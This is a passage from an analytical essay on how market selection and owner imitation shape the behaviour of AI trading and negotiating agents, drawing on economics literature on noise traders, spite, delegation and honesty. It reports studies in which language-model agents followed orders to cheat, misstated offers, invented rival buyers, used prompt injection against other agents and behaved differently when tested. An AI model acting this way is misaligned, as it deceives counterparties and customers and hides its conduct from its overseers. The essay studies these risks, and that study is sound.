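Closed-end funds provide some evidence that this kind of risk exists. A closed-end fund owns shares in other companies, and its own shares trade on an exchange. The fund's shares should together cost what its holdings are worth, but they have often sold for much less. In 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel recommended buying funds at discounts of 20–30%, but warned that the discounts might widen. De Long and colleagues think the discounts exist because of this risk. The discounts are good evidence that rational investors don't always correct prices,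 but they don't show that noise traders get richer.

### Copying by returns

People in this model don't live long enough to build up fortunes, so De Long and colleagues studied how strategies spread by imitation. In each generation, a few newcomers switch to whichever strategy earned more in the previous generation, as a pension fund might when looking for a new money manager.

If dividends are certain, there is a tipping point, which is at about 37% noise traders with the numbers above and an overestimate of 2 cents. Above it, noise traders make the share so risky that rational investors hardly bet against them, and the noise traders tend to take over. Below it, rational investors bet heavily against the noise traders, who tend to disappear.

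If dividends are uncertain and imitation is gradual, optimistic noise traders never die out. When they are rare, rational investors own most of the risky shares and need a good return to hold them. A few optimists can then each hold more of these shares than a rational investor does, and earn that return while barely moving the price.

If newcomers instead copy the strategy that left its users more satisfied, taking risk into account, noise traders almost disappear. De Long and colleagues think newcomers are more likely to copy the strategy with the higher returns, because investors tend to credit a high return to skill and overlook the risk behind it. Owners who copy whichever AI agent made the most money are also judging by returns and overlooking risk.

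### Average returns and typical growth

Noise traders can earn more on average and still fail to survive. De Long and colleagues warned that the noise traders in their model might be poor "virtually for certain" in the long run, with a small chance of enormous wealth that keeps the average high.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied traders who misjudge how variable returns are. They found that such traders can come to hold most of the wealth, even though they take too much risk and consume more than rational investors do. But the model assumes that these traders don't affect prices.

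A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a risky asset pays an average of *m* a year more than a safe one, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of *s*. If a trader keeps a fraction *f* of its wealth in the risky asset and reinvests everything, then

typical growth above the safe rate = *fm* − *f*²*s*² ÷ 2

The first term is the average extra return, and the second is the growth lost to volatility. For example, a trader who loses 50% and then gains 50% has an average return of zero but ends up down by a quarter. The lost growth rises with the square of *f*, so doubling the stake doubles the average extra return but quadruples the lost growth.

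Let *m* be 5% and *s* be 20%. Every trader in the table has a relative risk aversion of 3 and picks the stake that would be right if its belief about the variance were true.

| Believed variance | Wealth in risky asset | Average extra return | Typical growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Half the truth | 83% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| A fifth of the truth | 208% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| A tenth of the truth | 417% | 20.8% | −13.9% |

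(A stake above 100% means that the trader borrows.)

A trader who thinks the variance is half its true size grows their wealth faster than one who estimates it correctly. Fear of losses keeps the correct trader's stake well below the 125% that would maximise growth, and underestimating the risk partly offsets that fear. Any estimate between a fifth of the true variance and the true variance leads to faster growth than the correct one. An overconfident gambler beat a cautious one under the Kelly rule for the same reason.

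The boldest trader has by far the highest average return, but its wealth typically halves every five years relative to money kept in the safe asset. The average is high only because of a few histories in which the risky asset does extremely well.

Blume and Easley accept that noise traders can earn high returns but reject the 1991 argument for their survival, because its prices come from outside the model and so the traders aren't really trading with one another. If noise traders came to own nearly everything, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational traders might be able to profit from those mistakes.

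Blume and Easley also object to the 1991 paper's claim that bad luck may ruin any single noise trader but not noise traders as a group. Suppose 1,000 noise traders each toss their own coin every round. Heads multiplies a trader's wealth by 1.8 and tails by 0.4. The average multiplier is 1.1, so the total wealth of an infinite crowd would grow by 10% a round forever. But a trader who tosses one head and one tail ends up with only 72% of the wealth they had before. After 500 rounds, the 1,000 traders together would almost certainly have less money than one of them started with. Blume and Easley conclude that the group's survival is a mathematical artefact of assuming infinitely many traders.

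*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) also relies on an infinite crowd, but part of the argument holds without one. If one ferry is sound and another leaks, every rational passenger boards the sound one, while irrational passengers board either. If the sound ferry sinks, all the rational passengers drown and only irrational ones are left. Kuhle proves that when this choice is repeated, rational types eventually go extinct, while some of every mixed type survive.

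If numbers are finite and no one is replaced, the mixed types die out too. But suppose owners restore each type to 1,000 after every round by copying its survivors, and the sound ferry sinks one time in ten. The rational type then lasts ten rounds on average. A type that picks the sound ferry only 90% of the time loses more members in an ordinary round, but it will almost certainly have some on each ferry, so it can continue indefinitely. A thousand copies of one excellent trading agent would resemble the rational passengers if they all made the same trades.

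### When noise traders move prices

In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) let prices respond to noise traders and found that some still survive. In their model, two traders each start with half the stock market and consume nothing until a distant final date. One knows how fast dividends tend to grow, and the other consistently gets it wrong.

If both have logarithmic utility, the noise trader vanishes. If both are more cautious than that, a moderately optimistic noise trader survives and the rational trader vanishes. Pessimists and extreme optimists vanish. With risk aversion *c* and dividend volatility *s*, an overestimate of the yearly growth rate counts as moderate if it is smaller than

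2 × (*c* − 1) × *s*²

For a risk aversion of 3 and a volatility of 15%, that is 9 percentage points. A trader who expected dividends to grow by 10% a year when the true rate was 2% would drive out one who knew the true rate. Again, the rational trader takes too little risk to maximise growth, and optimism brings the other trader closer to the level of risk that does.

Kogan and colleagues assume a complete market, as do the theorems in which accurate traders win. They reach a different result mainly because their traders keep everything invested until the end, so a cautious trader can't offset slow growth by saving more. The total wealth in their economy also has no fixed limit. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) similarly separates how traders in complete markets spread their consumption over time from how they spread it over possible events.

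An AI agent usually controls only the bets, while its owner decides how much to withdraw. If owners leave the profits in the account, agents compete on growth alone, and an agent that takes slightly more risk than its owner would like may well grow its account faster than one that follows its owner's preferences exactly.

Mistaken traders can also survive because a market is incomplete, meaning nobody can bet against the mistake. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles a trader's money each period. One trader knows this, and another always expects the money to triple. Given their preferences, a higher expected return makes them save more, so the optimist saves 37.5% of its wealth each period and the other saves 25%. If they start with equal wealth, the trader who is right has less than 2% of their joint wealth after ten periods.

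With one more asset, which paid out only if the money tripled, the correct trader could sell that worthless asset to the optimist every period and take the optimist's money. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived. They chose the result first and then found numbers that would produce it. But they also describe work by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out of a market where the only assets are money and one risky asset.

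Markets for ordinary goods and services are incomplete in this sense. If Ben's agent is too optimistic about the resale value of old bicycles, Ana can refuse to follow it, but she can't buy a contract that pays her when Ben's stock fails to sell. Ben's mistake will cost him money, but no trader can speed up the loss by betting against him.

### Slow exits and lasting influence

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* found that the noise traders who do vanish may take a very long time to vanish. In the model of Kogan and colleagues, when both traders have logarithmic utility, one who misestimates yearly growth by *e* typically loses relative wealth at a rate of *e*² ÷ (2*s*²) a year, where *s* is volatility. With an error of one percentage point and volatility of 15%, that trader's relative wealth halves about every 310 years.

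Trading more often doesn't speed up selection against errors about growth. A trader who watches prices every second learns a lot about how volatile they are, but learns about their average growth rate only over years. An error about growth can't cost a trader money any faster than that evidence comes in. Developers replace their models within months, so this kind of error would almost never affect which agents survive.

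Kogan and colleagues also found that noise traders can affect prices after losing nearly all their wealth. Their simplest example is a stock that will pay something between nothing and $1. A rational investor alone would value it at 50 cents. Then a trader with almost no money arrives and spends most of it on claims that pay out only if the stock does terribly. The rational investor most needs money in that case, so even small purchases make the claims much more expensive. The stock's price falls to about 25 cents, however little money the trader has.

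In a longer example, a pessimist underestimates growth by 4.5 percentage points a year in an economy that lasts 400 years. By year 150, the rational trader almost certainly owns nearly all the wealth. Yet the stock's return for each unit of risk is still about three times what it would be without the pessimist, because the pessimist has put all their remaining money into bets on disaster.

Traders can also survive without affecting prices. Blume and Easley report a result by Scott Condie about traders who dislike unknown odds and plan for the worst case they consider possible. If the economy's total wealth is certain, such traders can survive alongside rational ones, but they have no effect on prices. If total wealth is risky and the true odds lie well inside the range they consider, they vanish. So we can't tell which types of trader influence the market just from which types survive.

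### Mixed markets

Wealth dynamics aren't the only way to model selection. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, uses the replicator rule for a market with two types, disciplined traders and traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Each type's fitness depends on how common the other is. Disciplined traders profit from the mispricing that the others cause. The others benefit from disciplined traders, who keep prices close to true values and are ready to buy and sell. In Zhang's numerical example,

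fitness of disciplined traders = 1 + share of heuristic traders − 0.4

fitness of heuristic traders = 1 + 0.6 × share of disciplined traders

The 0.4 is the extra cost of trading with discipline, such as gathering information. The two fitnesses are equal when 37.5% of traders are disciplined, and the market settles there from any mixed starting point. Disciplined traders multiply when they are rarer than that, because there is more mispricing to exploit, and decline when they are more common, because they compete the profits away.

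Cheap AI trading would mainly lower the cost of discipline. But even if that cost fell from 0.4 to zero, the disciplined share of traders would rise only to 62.5%. Heuristic traders would disappear only if trading cost them at least 0.6 more than it cost disciplined traders.

Zhang also considers markets in which each type harms the other. The balance point then becomes a tipping point. If the threshold is 37.5%, disciplined traders take over a market where they start at 40% and disappear from one where they start at 35%. Zhang suggests that AI could push a market into this condition if many traders used similar models and data and reacted the same way at the same time, as quantitative funds did in August 2007.

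The model shows that cheaper analysis need not eliminate poor judgement, but it can't show how much will remain, because Zhang assumes the benefits that each type gets from the other rather than deriving them from prices or estimating them from data. In 2008, Blume and Easley criticised models that apply the replicator rule to a simple market without showing that real traders imitate one another in that way. The rule suits AI agents better than human investors, since owners do copy agents, but the payoffs still need evidence.

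### Bold agents

Bold AI agents could spread even if they don't survive in the long run, because owners choose between agents after weeks or months. Over such periods, even the most reckless trader in the growth table often looks good. If it and the correct trader hold the same risky asset, the reckless one has a 48% chance of being ahead after a month, 42% after a year, and about 25% after ten years. When it is ahead, it is usually far ahead, so after a good month for the asset, the top-ranked agents will tend to be those that borrowed the most.

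An owner could adjust for risk, as the more careful imitators do in De Long and colleagues' model, but would need to know how much risk each agent took. That is fairly easy to work out for an agent that holds a portfolio of listed shares, and much harder for one that signs contracts or makes promises to customers.

None of these models includes honesty either, and a bold trader may be honest. But the models weaken the argument that competition will quickly remove agents that cheat more than is good for them.

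Suppose an agent gains $20 from each bluff and has a 1% chance of exposure, which would cost its owner $5,000 in refunds and legal fees. The agent ignores this risk because it thinks exposure is too unlikely to matter. Each bluff loses the owner $30 on average. But after 50 bluffs, about 60% of such agents have never been caught, and each of those is $1,000 ahead of an honest agent. Owners who copy the top earners at that point will copy the bluffers.

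## When harming rivals pays, and what owners ask of their agents

Owners who copy the top earners are selecting by rank, and an agent can rise in rank by making others earn less, even if it lowers its own earnings too. Biologists call this spite. The replicator rule allows it because the rule divides each type's fitness by the average, so a type can also gain share by lowering the average proportionally more than its own fitness. A single agent can change the average substantially in a market of two or three agents, but not in a market of thousands.

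In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) used this possibility to challenge Friedman's claim that competition favours profit maximisers. If a firm large enough to affect its rivals' profits gives up some of its own profit in a way that costs them more, their chance of survival falls further than its own.

### Losing less than a rival

In an invented example, Ana's and Ben's agents are the only sellers of a bicycle bell, and each decides every morning how many to make. The price in dollars is 15 minus the total number of bells they make that day, and each bell costs $3 to make. If each agent makes the number that earns it the most, given what the other makes, both make 4. The price is then $7, and each agent earns $16 a day. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium.

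Now Ben's agent makes 5 instead. The price falls to $6, so Ben's agent earns $15 and Ana's earns $12. Ben earns a dollar less than before, so the change looks like a mistake from his accounts alone. But his agent now earns more than Ana's, so anyone comparing the two would copy his.

If Ben's agent makes *b* bells and Ana's makes *a*, each bell earns 12 − *a* − *b*, so

Ben's lead = (12 − *a* − *b*) × (*b* − *a*)

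When *b* is 6, this equals (6 − *a*)², which is never negative. An agent that makes 6 bells therefore never earns less than its rival, however many the rival makes. Even if Ana's agent makes 7, Ben's loses $6 and hers loses $7. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, credit Schaffer with the general result for two firms, which is that the output at which price equals cost is evolutionarily stable. Once that output is common, a few newcomers that make a different amount can't displace it.

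### Copying the leader

Firms can reach this point without anyone intending to hurt a rival. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, studied firms that usually imitate success and occasionally try something at random. In the long run they all produce the competitive output. The bell market might get there like this:

| What happens | Ben's bells | Ana's bells | Price | Ben's profit | Ana's profit |
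|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual equilibrium | 4 | 4 | $7 | $16 | $16 |
| Ben's agent tries 5 | 5 | 4 | $6 | $15 | $12 |
| Ana copies it | 5 | 5 | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Ben's agent tries 6 | 6 | 5 | $4 | $6 | $5 |
| Ana copies it | 6 | 6 | $3 | $0 | $0 |

The process then stops, because an agent that tries 5 or 7 does worse than one that stays at 6. Each act of copying looked sensible at the time, but together they cost both owners all their profit.

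Buyers gain $40 a day by the standard measure, which adds up the difference between the most each buyer would have paid and the price. The sellers lose $32 a day. So an agent can be aggressive towards its rival and still leave people better off on balance. In this case, it also hasn't lied to anyone or broken an agreement.

The effect also shrinks as the number of firms grows, since a market with many firms is already close to competitive. With ten sellers of bells, imitation would lower the price only from $4.09 to $3, and with a hundred sellers, only from $3.12 to $3.

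Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) proved in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that, in theory, the result fails if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs than the others. Suppose both agents make 6 bells, but Ben pays $2 a day less in rent. If his agent cuts back to 5, it earns $5 from bells and saves $2 on rent, which puts it ahead of Ana's $6. She copies the cut, unaware that the rent made the difference. If firms can change their output in small enough steps, the market drifts among all possible output levels.

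People in the laboratory behaved as if the flaw didn't exist. Apesteguia and colleagues put 45 students into groups of three for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how their choices determined their earnings, but they saw what the others chose and earned. The usual equilibrium was 30 units each, and the competitive output was 40. Groups with equal costs averaged 34.1 units per member, and groups in which one member had a hidden bonus averaged 34.7. Profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level in both kinds of group.

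Sixty rounds may be too few, though. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) ran a similar game for 1,200 rounds in *From imitation to collusion*. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 rounds, began to fall after 100, and ended at highly collusive levels. People who started as imitators apparently learned that restraint was more profitable. That should worry buyers if AI agents learn the same way, since pricing agents can play 1,200 rounds very quickly.

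Competition by rank does not always help buyers, either. Alós-Ferrer and Ania extend the argument to contests and to shared resources. Suppose two agents compete for a $100 commission by buying advertising, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Agents that maximise profit spend $25 each, while agents that maximise their lead spend $50 each, which uses up the whole prize. The customer may get nothing from the extra advertisements. The same pressure leads agents to use a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, so heavily that nobody makes a profit.

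### Which rivals count

To get ahead through spite, an agent has to harm the agents it is compared with. Suppose Ana and Ben both sell bells, and Ben spends $100 on fake reviews that cost Ana $300. If they are the only two sellers, he gains $200 on her. But if Carla also sells bells and all three started out even, she is now ahead of Ben without spending anything, and owners who copy the leader will copy her. Making too many bells avoids this problem because the low price hurts every other seller.

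Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, calculates how much the comparison group matters. In his model, firms compete in several separate, identical markets, and a new strategy spreads if it earns more than the average of all other firms, including those in markets it can't affect. In the bell market, his formula gives a stable output of 6 bells per seller with one pair of sellers, 4.5 with two pairs and 4.07 with ten. With very many pairs, output approaches 4, the ordinary equilibrium.

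The design of rankings is therefore important for AI agents. An agent gains almost nothing by hurting a particular rival when its developer compares its results across thousands of unrelated markets, but it does gain when a platform ranks the three sellers of one product against each other.

Ireland also considers what happens if nobody copies a firm that is losing money. If Ana and Ben each had to pay $9 a day in rent, making 6 bells each would bankrupt them both. Under this restriction they would stop at about 5.1 bells each, which is where profit reaches zero and is still well above 4.

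### Choosing an agent's goals

In the cases discussed so far, nobody wanted an aggressive agent. Aggressive agents spread because people copied whichever agent ranked first. But an owner may deliberately choose an agent that pursues something besides profit, and in some markets this raises the owner's own profit.

In the mid-1980s, the economist John Vickers showed how this works, using a model in which owners hire managers to set output. Suppose Ben tells his agent to value each bell it sells at $3 more than the profit on it, and Ana's agent knows this. Ben's agent will make a lot of bells, so the best Ana's can do is cut back. Ben's ends up making 6 and Ana's makes 3, at a price of $6, so Ben earns $18 and Ana earns $9. Ben couldn't have done this just by threatening to make 6. Nobody would have believed him, because a seller who cares only about profit does best with 4.5 when Ana's agent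 makes 3. The instruction makes the threat credible because an agent that follows it does best by making 6.

Ana can do the same. If both owners choose the best instructions they can, each sets a bonus of $2.40 per bell. Each agent then makes 4.8 bells and earns $11.52, instead of the $16 it would have earned if both agents cared only about profit. Neither owner can gain by being the only one to drop the bonus. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd found the same tendency to over-reward production when firms compete on quantity, although uncertainty about costs reduces it.

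Owners who compete on price want the opposite. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation then moves the market towards collusion. Take two shops whose bicycles are similar but not identical, so that customers don't all rush to the cheaper one. Let each shop's sales be

12 − 3 × own mark-up + 2 × rival's mark-up

If both agents simply maximise profit, each charges a mark-up of $3 and earns $27. But when one shop raises its price, the other shop's most profitable price rises too, so an owner gains from having an agent that is known to be reluctant to cut prices. In equilibrium, each owner tells the agent to treat every sale as costing 80 cents more than it does. Mark-ups rise to $3.60 and profits to $30.24, at the customers' expense, even though the owners have made no agreement and the agents have not communicated.

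An owner's preference for a tough or a gentle agent can therefore depend on whether a rival retreats or fights back under pressure. Neither preference is about honesty. The gentle agents help each other at customers' expense, whereas the agents that made too many bells hurt each other and benefited customers.

Selection and deliberate choice also lead to different degrees of aggression. Ireland finds that more aggressive managers can always outcompete those in Vickers's model, unless the firms they affect are a negligible part of the comparison. With two pairs of bell sellers, the stable bonus is $3.75, and each firm earns only $7.88. An owner who copies whichever agent is ahead won't avoid this aggression, though one who thinks the problem through might avoid some of it.

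### Secret instructions

This assumes that the rival knows what the agent is trying to do. Suppose Ben announces the $3 bonus and Ana's agent cuts back to 3 bells, but nobody can inspect his agent's prompt. If Ben quietly deletes the bonus, his agent makes 4.5 bells and earns $20.25 instead of $18. Ana's agent, expecting this, has no reason to cut back, so both agents return to making 4 bells. Michael Katz made the general point in 1991 that, in simple settings like this one, a contract outsiders can't see doesn't work as a commitment.

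Most owners keep their prompts private and can rewrite them in seconds, so a prompt alone is a poor commitment. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) treats a seller's prompt as a strategy that stays fixed while the agent trades. That is reasonable for a short trading session, but over a month the owner may change the prompt many times. A model name displayed by the platform is harder to fake, as is a long public record. Such signals could make either an honest or an aggressive disposition valuable.

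An owner can still influence a rival without revealing its own agent's instructions, if the rival's agent reacts to the market. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, studied two pricing algorithms that gradually learn to undercut each other at speeds their owners choose. The price always ends up at the competitive level, and the owners care about the profits they make before it gets there.

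In the main example, undercutting gains a firm 1 if the rival's price is high and 2 if it is already low. So when one algorithm starts cutting its price, the other learns to cut faster too. An owner whose rival learns at speed 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91, even though a faster algorithm would reach the better price sooner. In markets where undercutting gains more when the rival's price is high, every owner wants the fastest algorithm available. The mathematics covers only simple learning rules with two prices, which are much simpler than a language model that can read a competitor's website. But it suggests that owners could keep prices high for a while without programming anything that resembles an agreement.

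### What people ask of machines

Owners usually set a language model agent's goals in ordinary words, and the wording affects how the agent behaves. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Phelps and Russell, who told models to be cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish. The models' donations and their cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma changed accordingly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites work by Imas and colleagues, who found that when people delegated bargaining, the results still varied a lot depending on who had delegated it.

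Some owners look for tactics that would be impossible against a person. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for agents that took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Ordinary negotiation theory couldn't explain some of the results, including the value of prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains text designed to take control of the other agent.

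*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about honesty, from 13 experiments. In the basic task, people watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Reporting all sixes would earn about 25 cents more on average than reporting honestly.

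In the first experiment, 597 people either made the reports themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it by writing out what to report for each roll, choosing example data to train it on, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Rules for each roll | about 75% |
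| Choosing training data | about 50% |
| Turning the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people never have to state the lie. Ben could do something similar by telling his agent to "get the best price you can" and not reading its messages.

Instructions in plain language had a milder effect. When 390 people wrote orders for both a human agent and a machine in a die task, about a quarter of the orders asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human. Across this task and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the orders to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, however, carried out about 95% of such orders in the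 die task and 60% in the tax task.

Warnings helped, especially when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. General reminders about fairness helped less. An owner who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban, so the developer or the platform would have to add one for each task.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, and lying in the die task hurt only the experimenter. The tax task is somewhat better because the tax went to the Red Cross. Neither task included a customer who might catch the lie and go elsewhere, so the experiments don't show what owners would ask for if dishonesty could lose them customers.

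In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing a series of its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Boudry and Friederich expect this kind of choice to keep AI tame, but in this small test people chose dishonest agents that served them well.

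An owner can also make an agent behave worse without asking it to. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models. Some agents had only written instructions, while others could consult a user, played by another language model, as they bargained. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average and tended to open with bolder offers, but they also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often. The misconduct ranged from misstating the other side's last offer to threatening to go to buyers who didn't exist, which is close to Ben's bluff.

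The misconduct didn't bring in the extra money. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and earnings, and when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared but the misconduct continued. Selection on profit would therefore not have favoured the misconduct directly. But if owners chose the set-up with a user because it earned more, the extra misconduct would spread with it.

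## How detection and reputation make honesty pay

The negotiating agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment lost nothing by misbehaving. But a dishonest agent could lose a lot if other traders recognised its dishonesty before dealing with it, or found out afterwards and took their business elsewhere. Economists developed the theory of both cases to describe people, and much of it also applies to software.

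### Recognising an honest partner

The economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can be profitable if other people can see it. His example in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) is blushing. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but being known to blush when lying is a great advantage wherever a deal requires trust. That reputation helps people commit themselves to promises they will later be tempted to break.

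In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every dishonest person is born with a D on their forehead. Honest people would refuse to deal with them, so dishonest people would have to trade with each other and would die out. In reality, dishonest people survive because investigating everyone's character takes a lot of time and effort.

The swap described earlier shows how the cost of checking matters. Two honest agents earn $3 each, an honest agent that meets a cheat earns nothing while the cheat earns $5, and two cheats earn $1 each. Now let an agent pay 50 cents for a reliable check that secures an honest partner. An honest agent that checks always earns $2.50. One that takes its chances earns $3 with probability *h*, the honest share of the population, and nothing otherwise. Checking therefore pays if

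3 − 0.5 > 3*h*, which means *h* < 5/6

If 60% of agents are honest, they all check their partners and earn $2.50, while the cheats, who can deal only with each other, earn $1, so the honest share grows. If 90% are honest, cheats are rare enough that nobody checks. Honest agents then average $2.70 and cheats average $4.60, so cheats multiply until checking is worth the cost again. The two types coexist when about five in six agents are honest.

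The cheaper the check, the fewer agents cheat. If it cost 10 cents, about 97% of agents would be honest, and at $1.50, 50% would be. Above $2, an honest agent that paid for the check would earn less than the $1 that cheats make from one another, and honesty would die out.

Werner Güth, an economist, and Hartmut Kliemt, a philosopher, studied the same problem in a game where only one side takes a risk. The first agent decides whether to trust the second, for instance by paying in advance. Suppose each earns $4 if the first agent doesn't trust the second, and $7 if it does and the second repays that trust. If the second cheats instead, it gets $10 and the first gets nothing. A check costs the first agent 80 cents each time it has to decide whether to trust.

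With these invented numbers, the formulas in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) give a balance point where 80% of agents are honest and half of all agents check. At that point a check saves $4 in one deal out of five, which on average equals its cost. A cheat earns $4 from the half of its partners that check and $10 from the other half, for an average of $7, the same as an honest agent earns.

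But the population never settles at that balance point. When cheats are rare, agents that check waste money and lose ground to agents that don't. Unchecked cheats then multiply, which makes checking profitable again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely around the balance point. In Güth and Kliemt's earlier work, traders decided whether each check was worth buying, and the shares converged. The cycles appear when checking is a habit that spreads according to how well it pays. If owners copy one another's whole set-ups, including the checks, fraud might therefore come in waves.

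Imperfect checks create a more serious problem when honest agents are rare. If the check is right 90% of the time, the balance point in this example moves to 72% honest agents, which is not much worse. But if fewer than about 13% of agents are honest, too many of those that pass are cheats for a favourable result to justify trust. All trade then stops, so honest agents can't out-earn cheats and become more common again. A market that has lost nearly all its honest agents may need something besides better traders to recover. *Competition or Co-operation* (Güth and Kliemt, 1994) found that if no one can check at all and agents sometimes trust by mistake, honesty disappears from any starting point.

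Slightly better screening may also achieve nothing. In Ederer and Min's model, a receiver has some chance of detecting a sender's lie, and the sender lies more often as that chance rises. Until detection is good enough, the extra lies cancel its benefit, leaving neither side better or worse off.

### When nobody can tell

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya considered what happens when agents can't see each other's dispositions. Partners then treat an honest agent and a cheat alike, so the cheat gets the same opportunities and keeps what it gains by cheating. Selection therefore favours agents that act as if they cared only about their own payoff. Ben's agent had this advantage when bicycle sellers couldn't tell it from Ana's and quoted both the same price.

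Dekel and colleagues found that universal cheating may stop being stable if agents even occasionally get a signal that fully reveals the other's disposition. For example, a few newcomers might cheat everyone except agents they recognise for certain as their own kind. They would earn the usual $1 against ordinary cheats and $3 when two of them recognised each other, so their share of the population would grow.

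The signal has to be informative, though. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proved that an almost uninformative signal can't upset this kind of equilibrium, however often agents receive it. If the newcomers are 1% of the market and mistake half of all cheats for friends, they lose about 50 cents per deal to those mistakes and gain at most 2 cents from recognising each other. Occasional thorough audits may therefore promote honesty more than frequent weak signals.

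Hidden honesty can also survive if agents don't meet at random. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability *r* and a random agent otherwise. A few honest agents in a market full of cheats earn $3*r* per deal, while the cheats earn $1, so the honest agents spread if *r* is above one third. They take over if it is above one half. A platform that admitted only screened agents could create this sorting, even if its members knew nothing about one another.

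Adriani and Sonderegger (2009), in *Trust, Introspection, and Market Participation*, suggest another way honesty can pay. In their model, people judge others by themselves, so trustworthy people expect more honesty and are less afraid to trade. Their gains from the extra deals may offset what they lose to cheats. An honest AI agent would benefit this way only if it also judged others by itself, and only in a market where that optimism wasn't too far wrong.

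Even when honesty is profitable, selection may not produce agents that care about anyone. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton criticise models of how preferences evolve for assuming that agents always play an equilibrium given their preferences. Without that assumption, an agent that cares only about profit could follow a rule of dealing fairly and earn as much as a kind agent. Its customers might not notice the difference until the rule stopped being profitable.

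### Are AI agents easier to read?

A blush is useful evidence because few people can produce or suppress one at will, although some game theorists doubt that faces reveal character reliably. An AI agent's assurances are much easier to fake, since Ben's agent can write as warmly as Ana's with no extra effort. A trial deal is better evidence, but Christiano's warning about models that detect tests also applies, since a dishonest agent could behave well on small orders and wait to cheat on a large one.

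On the other hand, people and other programs can inspect software. Tennenholtz's program that delivers only to exact copies of itself is fragile, because it would refuse to deliver to a copy with a single extra space in its code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads the other program's code and cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it cheats, so no program can exploit it.

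Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will find a proof. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is "two copies of DupocBot cooperate". The code guarantees that if a short enough proof of it exists, both copies will find the proof and cooperate. By the theorem, such a proof exists. If one owner replaced DupocBot with a program that cheats, the other copy would cheat too and that owner would earn less, so neither side gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

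Duclaux and colleagues also let eight such programs compete under the replicator rule. Every random starting mix they tried ended in full cooperation, although universal cheating was an equilibrium too, and other sets of programs gave nearly the same result. DupocBot usually shared the market with simpler cooperative programs that a cheat could have exploited if DupocBot had not been there. When the programs could learn less about one another, there was generally less cooperation. (Buyers may not welcome all of it, because sellers could use the same method to keep prices high.)

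Proving things about real agents is much harder, since their behaviour depends on billions of weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a looser version in which a language model reads the other side's code and estimates what it will do. Language models are fairly good at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time, and still reached 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better.

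But readable code did not guarantee that honesty would win. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous program. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Under the replicator rule, the plain maximisers took over completely in a coin-collecting game where a player loses two points when the other takes their coin. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so the starting mix would decide which prevailed. The boundary between the two outcomes is uncertain because the payoffs come from only ten runs per pairing.

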